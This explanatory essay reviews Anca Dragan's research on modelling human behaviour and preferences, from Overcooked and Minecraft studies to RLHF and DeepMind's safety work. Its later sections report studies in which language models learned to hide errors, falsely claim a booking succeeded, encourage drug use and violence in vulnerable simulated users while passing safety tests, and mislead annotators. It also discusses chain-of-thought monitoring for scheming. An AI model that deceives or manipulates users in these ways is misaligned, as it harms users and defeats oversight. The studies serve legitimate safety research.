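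The researchers tested the models on recordings of people playing three of the Overcooked layouts. At each step, each model predicted the player's next action from the player's earlier actions. The Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing. The new model predicted nearly as well as an imitation program trained on other people's games, although it was trained on no human play beforehand and had less than three minutes to learn a player's habits.

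This result is strong evidence against the Boltzmann-rational model, which predicted behaviour poorly even though the researchers knew the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that a system relying on the model could not infer the correct reward from such behaviour. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model can predict individual moves badly and still identify which of a few goals a person has. They left reward learning with the new model to future work.

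It is also unclear how much the better predictions help a partner. Laidlaw and Dragan trained partners with each model and tested them only with human proxies. Partners trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann-rational one. However, partners that could remember the other player's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, even though learning a person's habits was the point of the model. The researchers suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train. They justify using proxies by noting that proxy scores tracked scores with real people in the earlier study. But that study also found a smaller effect with people, who adapt in ways a proxy does not.

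### Partners trained without human data

Later work has made the rival explanation from 2019 look much stronger. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues proposed. They trained an agent with a copy of itself across a vast range of automatically generated kitchens. The agent scored higher with real people than agents that had trained with a population of partners.

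In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) varied the partners instead. Their method searches for simulated partners that can cook well but with whom the agent does badly, then trains the agent with them. Forty people played with this agent and five others, one of which had trained with an imitation of human play, as in the 2019 study. In a kitchen with two possible soups, the new agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In the simpler Counter Circuit layout, its score did not differ significantly from that method's.

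In the newest of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with many simulated partners in many generated kitchens, and also taught it to predict what would happen next. Then 73 people played with six AI partners in random order, in two layouts that were not part of the new agent's training. The new agent earned the highest scores, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. It also ranked first when tested with human proxies, so in this case testing with proxies alone would have identified the same best agent.

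Proxies can still misrepresent how well an agent will do with a particular person. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which used proxies and 40 real players, attributes the generally lower scores of human–AI teams to differences in people's experience with the game. A proxy trained on pooled recordings is unlikely to capture the range from novice to expert.

An agent can therefore learn to cook well with strangers without any data about people. This does not establish why the partner trained on human play did better in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues did not include a partner of that kind in their comparison. The imitation program was also simple and built from few games, so a better model of people might still improve the results of varied training.

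Overcooked also does not test reward learning, because the agent knows from the start that soup is worth 20 points and only has to coordinate. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that training an agent to cope with many possible partners does not produce an explicit model of the person, so this training cannot be used to infer what the person wants.

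## From robots to language models and Google DeepMind

Developers of language models need to infer what people want, unlike the designers of an Overcooked partner. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict these picks, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

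The prediction rule is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which Dragan co-wrote:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

They describe RLHF as a special case of reward-rational choice, the formalism from Dragan's lab. If three people in four prefer A and β is 1, the developer concludes that A is worth 1.1 more than B. If 99 in 100 prefer it, the gap is 4.6. The estimated strength of a preference therefore depends on how often people choose the less popular answer. The rule treats that answer as a mistake, even if it comes from someone with different tastes.

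If people follow the rule exactly and see everything the system did, enough comparisons reveal the value of every option up to a constant, which is enough for a system to find the best behaviour. Whether people do follow the rule is an empirical question. Researchers outside Dragan's lab have tested one part of it by studying what participants add up when they compare two trajectories. Dragan and her co-authors have used a proof to study evaluators who miss part of what happened, and simulations to study users whom a system can manipulate.

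### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards along each trajectory and tend to prefer the higher total. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this the dominant model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge each trajectory by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions.

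Suppose a delivery van earns 50 points on the move that reaches its destination and loses 1 point on every other move. It is six moves away, so the most it can earn is 45. One clip shows it making two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly. In a world without chance events, regret is:

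regret = most the van could earn from the start − (reward in the clip + most it could earn from the end)

After two moves towards the destination, the van can still earn 47, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. After two moves away, it can earn only 43, so its regret is 4. If the choice rule uses regret instead of reward, with lower regret counting as better and β at 1, the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

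Knox and colleagues tested both models with a van game of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught participants the rewards as sums of money, let them practise driving, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On answers not used to fit the models, the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, against 54% for total reward and 50% for a coin toss. The regret model did slightly better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

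The regret model's practical benefit depended on the amount of data. When Knox and colleagues learned a reward function from batches of 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a van that drove almost perfectly more often than the total-reward model did. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always produced one. Without extra pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to help it, the total-reward model did worse than random driving.

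These results have little bearing on the usual comparison of two chatbot answers. Each answer counts as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the preference models hardly differ in that case. The choice of preference model matters more for an AI agent that works through many steps. An evaluator must then decide whether to favour a lucky outcome or a sound decision, as with a lottery ticket that won but was a bad purchase.

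### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model, rather than taking the usual approach of looking for a model that fits people better. They again gave participants a reward function, then changed what participants saw, what they had learned or what question they answered. The table shows whether each change made answers fit the chosen model significantly better than a control group's answers did.

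| Change | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the total reward or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a demonstration. Rewording the question is far more practical. To encourage people to judge by total reward, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". For regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". In another version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, and a question meant to draw people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead. Wording can affect answers, but a designer may not be able to predict how.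 As in the first Overcooked study, the statistical tests treated each person's answers as independent.

Closer agreement with a model did not always help the system learn. People trained to judge by total reward did so, but their answers produced worse reward functions than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results include this exception. They attribute it to a weakness in the total-reward model that Knox and colleagues had identified. If a designer adds 2 points to every move, two clips of equal length still differ by the same amount, so people who judge by total reward give the same answers. But the van now gains a point for each ordinary move and earns the most by never arriving, and the system cannot determine from those answers which version is right.

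A critic could object that this research adapts people to an algorithm instead of the reverse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to answer. They also argue that every interface already affects the answers it collects, so developers should think of RLHF as a kind of survey. The argument about interfaces is persuasive, but their experiments could not test whether a person's own reward function stays the same, because the researchers had assigned it. Someone comparing two answers about politics or medicine may still be forming an opinion, and a leading question could change it.

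Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues thank Dragan for early contributions, so their study is not completely independent of her work. They also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. This behaviour is deliberate, so it is wrong to model it as random error.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

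Lang and colleagues analyse a different problem. An AI assistant might try to install some software, fail, and hide the error message. The user would then see an empty log, which could also mean that the assistant did nothing. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0. A user who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure values it at 0.1 × −6, or −0.6. They therefore prefer the empty log to the visible error, and RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

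The general proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then selects the behaviour that looks best. If this is not the behaviour that is truly best, it must look at least as good as the best behaviour while being worse, so the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, in which the system performs worse in order to make a good impression, for example by filling a log with needless detail.

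They also ask whether a developer could correct for this by modelling what the evaluator believes. Doing so sometimes recovers the values of all the trajectories, but in other cases even perfect knowledge of those beliefs leaves enough ambiguity for the system to behave arbitrarily badly.

The proof assumes an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Lang and colleagues say this rule is false in practice, but they consider it optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. That is a reasonable basis for a warning, but it does not establish how often the problem will occur. The frequency depends on what people conclude from an empty log, which a user study could measure. There is some evidence from real evaluators. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead language models to mislead annotators on factual and coding questions.

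### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this practice in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on such ratings. Because users rate one answer at a time rather than comparing two, they used a training method designed for such ratings instead of standard RLHF.

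All the users were simulated. In most scenarios, the same Llama model also played the user and supplied the ratings. In one scenario, a chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

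The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Another AI wrote each user's background, hinting that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved well with the others. It often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than before training. Adding safety training had little effect on the model's behaviour but improved its scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

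Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings do not represent most users, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority would reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but the model must also recognise those people, and real users may give much fainter clues than a background written to suggest gullibility. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but the risk in a real product depends on how users behave.

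### An assistant tested with 16 people

Assistance games may avoid these problems, because the assistant's score depends on what the person wants and not on how they rate it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Dragan, built one in the video game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The assistant has to infer the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 arrangements of blocks. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its moves.

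To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of human behavior. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. One model, trained by trial and error to build well with some randomness, approximated Boltzmann rationality. Others imitated the recordings or combined imitation with planning.

| Human model | Typical probability given to a person's next action | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
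|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| Best imitation | 1 in 7 | 41% |
| Best imitation with planning | 1 in 7 | 75% |
| Real people | not applicable | 80% |

The Boltzmann-style model predicted people's actions worse than any of the others, and worse than random guessing among all of the game's roughly 20,000 actions. It scored this low because it put high probability on the wrong actions, so a lower β would probably have improved its score. But it also built much faster than people do, which suggests that it described their abilities poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combined imitation with planning.

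They then recruited 16 people, each of whom built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The order varied, and participants did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the human expert's helpfulness at 4.0, the new assistant's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

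This is a real but small test of a finished assistant. It is weaker evidence about human models, because participants tried only the assistant trained with the chosen human model. The finding that Boltzmann-style models produce worse assistants comes from simulation. The study also does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because it did not include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues thought it would be too hard to judge single Minecraft moves in isolation.

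Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots by prompting a language model to play the user, perhaps after training it on real conversations. Another language model would judge whether the task was complete. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions. The simulated user would also be an assumption that needs the same checks as the Boltzmann model.

### Dragan's role at Google DeepMind

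On 21 February 2024, TechCrunch reported in *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* that Dragan would lead a new Google DeepMind organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. It would work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and on safeguards for Google's Gemini models. The safeguards included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and limiting bias. Dragan planned to split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley.

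An undated profile from the research organisation FAR.AI lists Dragan as Director, AI Safety and Alignment. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) does not mention Dragan, so her exact title since then is unconfirmed.

Dragan told TechCrunch in 2024 that the organisation aimed to help models understand human preferences and values, "to know what they don't know", and to "elicit informed oversight" from people. These aims resemble her Berkeley research on uncertain rewards and imperfect feedback, but they do not include a method for achieving them.

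Her more recent public writing is about monitoring AI systems. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Dragan and her former Berkeley colleague Rohin Shah argue that developers should preserve the ability to read an AI's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People could then monitor it for scheming and deception. The institute says that its essays are not Google's official view.

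One result from Dragan's research complicates this argument. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models a private space to reason and found that the models mostly justified whatever the training had rewarded. A monitor reading that reasoning might find excuses instead of a plan to deceive. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) give the general reply from DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which is that written reasoning is most often misleading on easy tasks, where a model does not need it, and that on hard tasks the model has to write out the steps that lead to its answer. This reply is less reassuring about the manipulation Williams and colleagues studied, because flattering a user may take very little reasoning.

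### DeepMind's work with human raters

Shah and Farquhar's summary does not name Dragan, so it is evidence of her colleagues' work, not of her own decisions. They refer readers to a 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for the team's overall plan. In the summary itself, they write most about monitoring AI agents, examining what happens inside models, testing for sabotage, and putting safety methods into Gemini, and little about models of human choice.

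Human judgement does feature in the team's work on amplified oversight, which tries to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. The team's study *Human-AI Complementarity* examined how AI can help human raters check the facts in AI-written answers. Giving raters evidence that an AI had found helped them a lot. Adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy, so more information did not always improve their judgement. Shah and Farquhar do not give the number of raters or the size of the effects.

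Another of the team's methods reduces the need for a perfect evaluator. It trains an AI on the approval of a supervisor who considers where each step might lead. The AI gains nothing from setting up a trick over several steps, even if the supervisor would have missed it. Lang and colleagues had considered modelling what an evaluator fails to see, whereas this method changes the AI's incentives. It still needs a supervisor who can recognise a good plan.

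DeepMind also treats manipulation as a severe risk. It added harmful manipulation as a category in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. Shah and Farquhar list a partner team's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, among the research behind the company's risk assessments, but do not describe its design or results.

The Berkeley practice may have influenced the rater study, since the two are similar and Dragan and Shah both worked on user studies before they joined DeepMind. But Dragan doesn't link the Berkeley experiments to any DeepMind procedure in her statements, and neither do Shah and Farquhar in their summary. They also don't mention a rule that researchers must test a human model on participants before they train with it.
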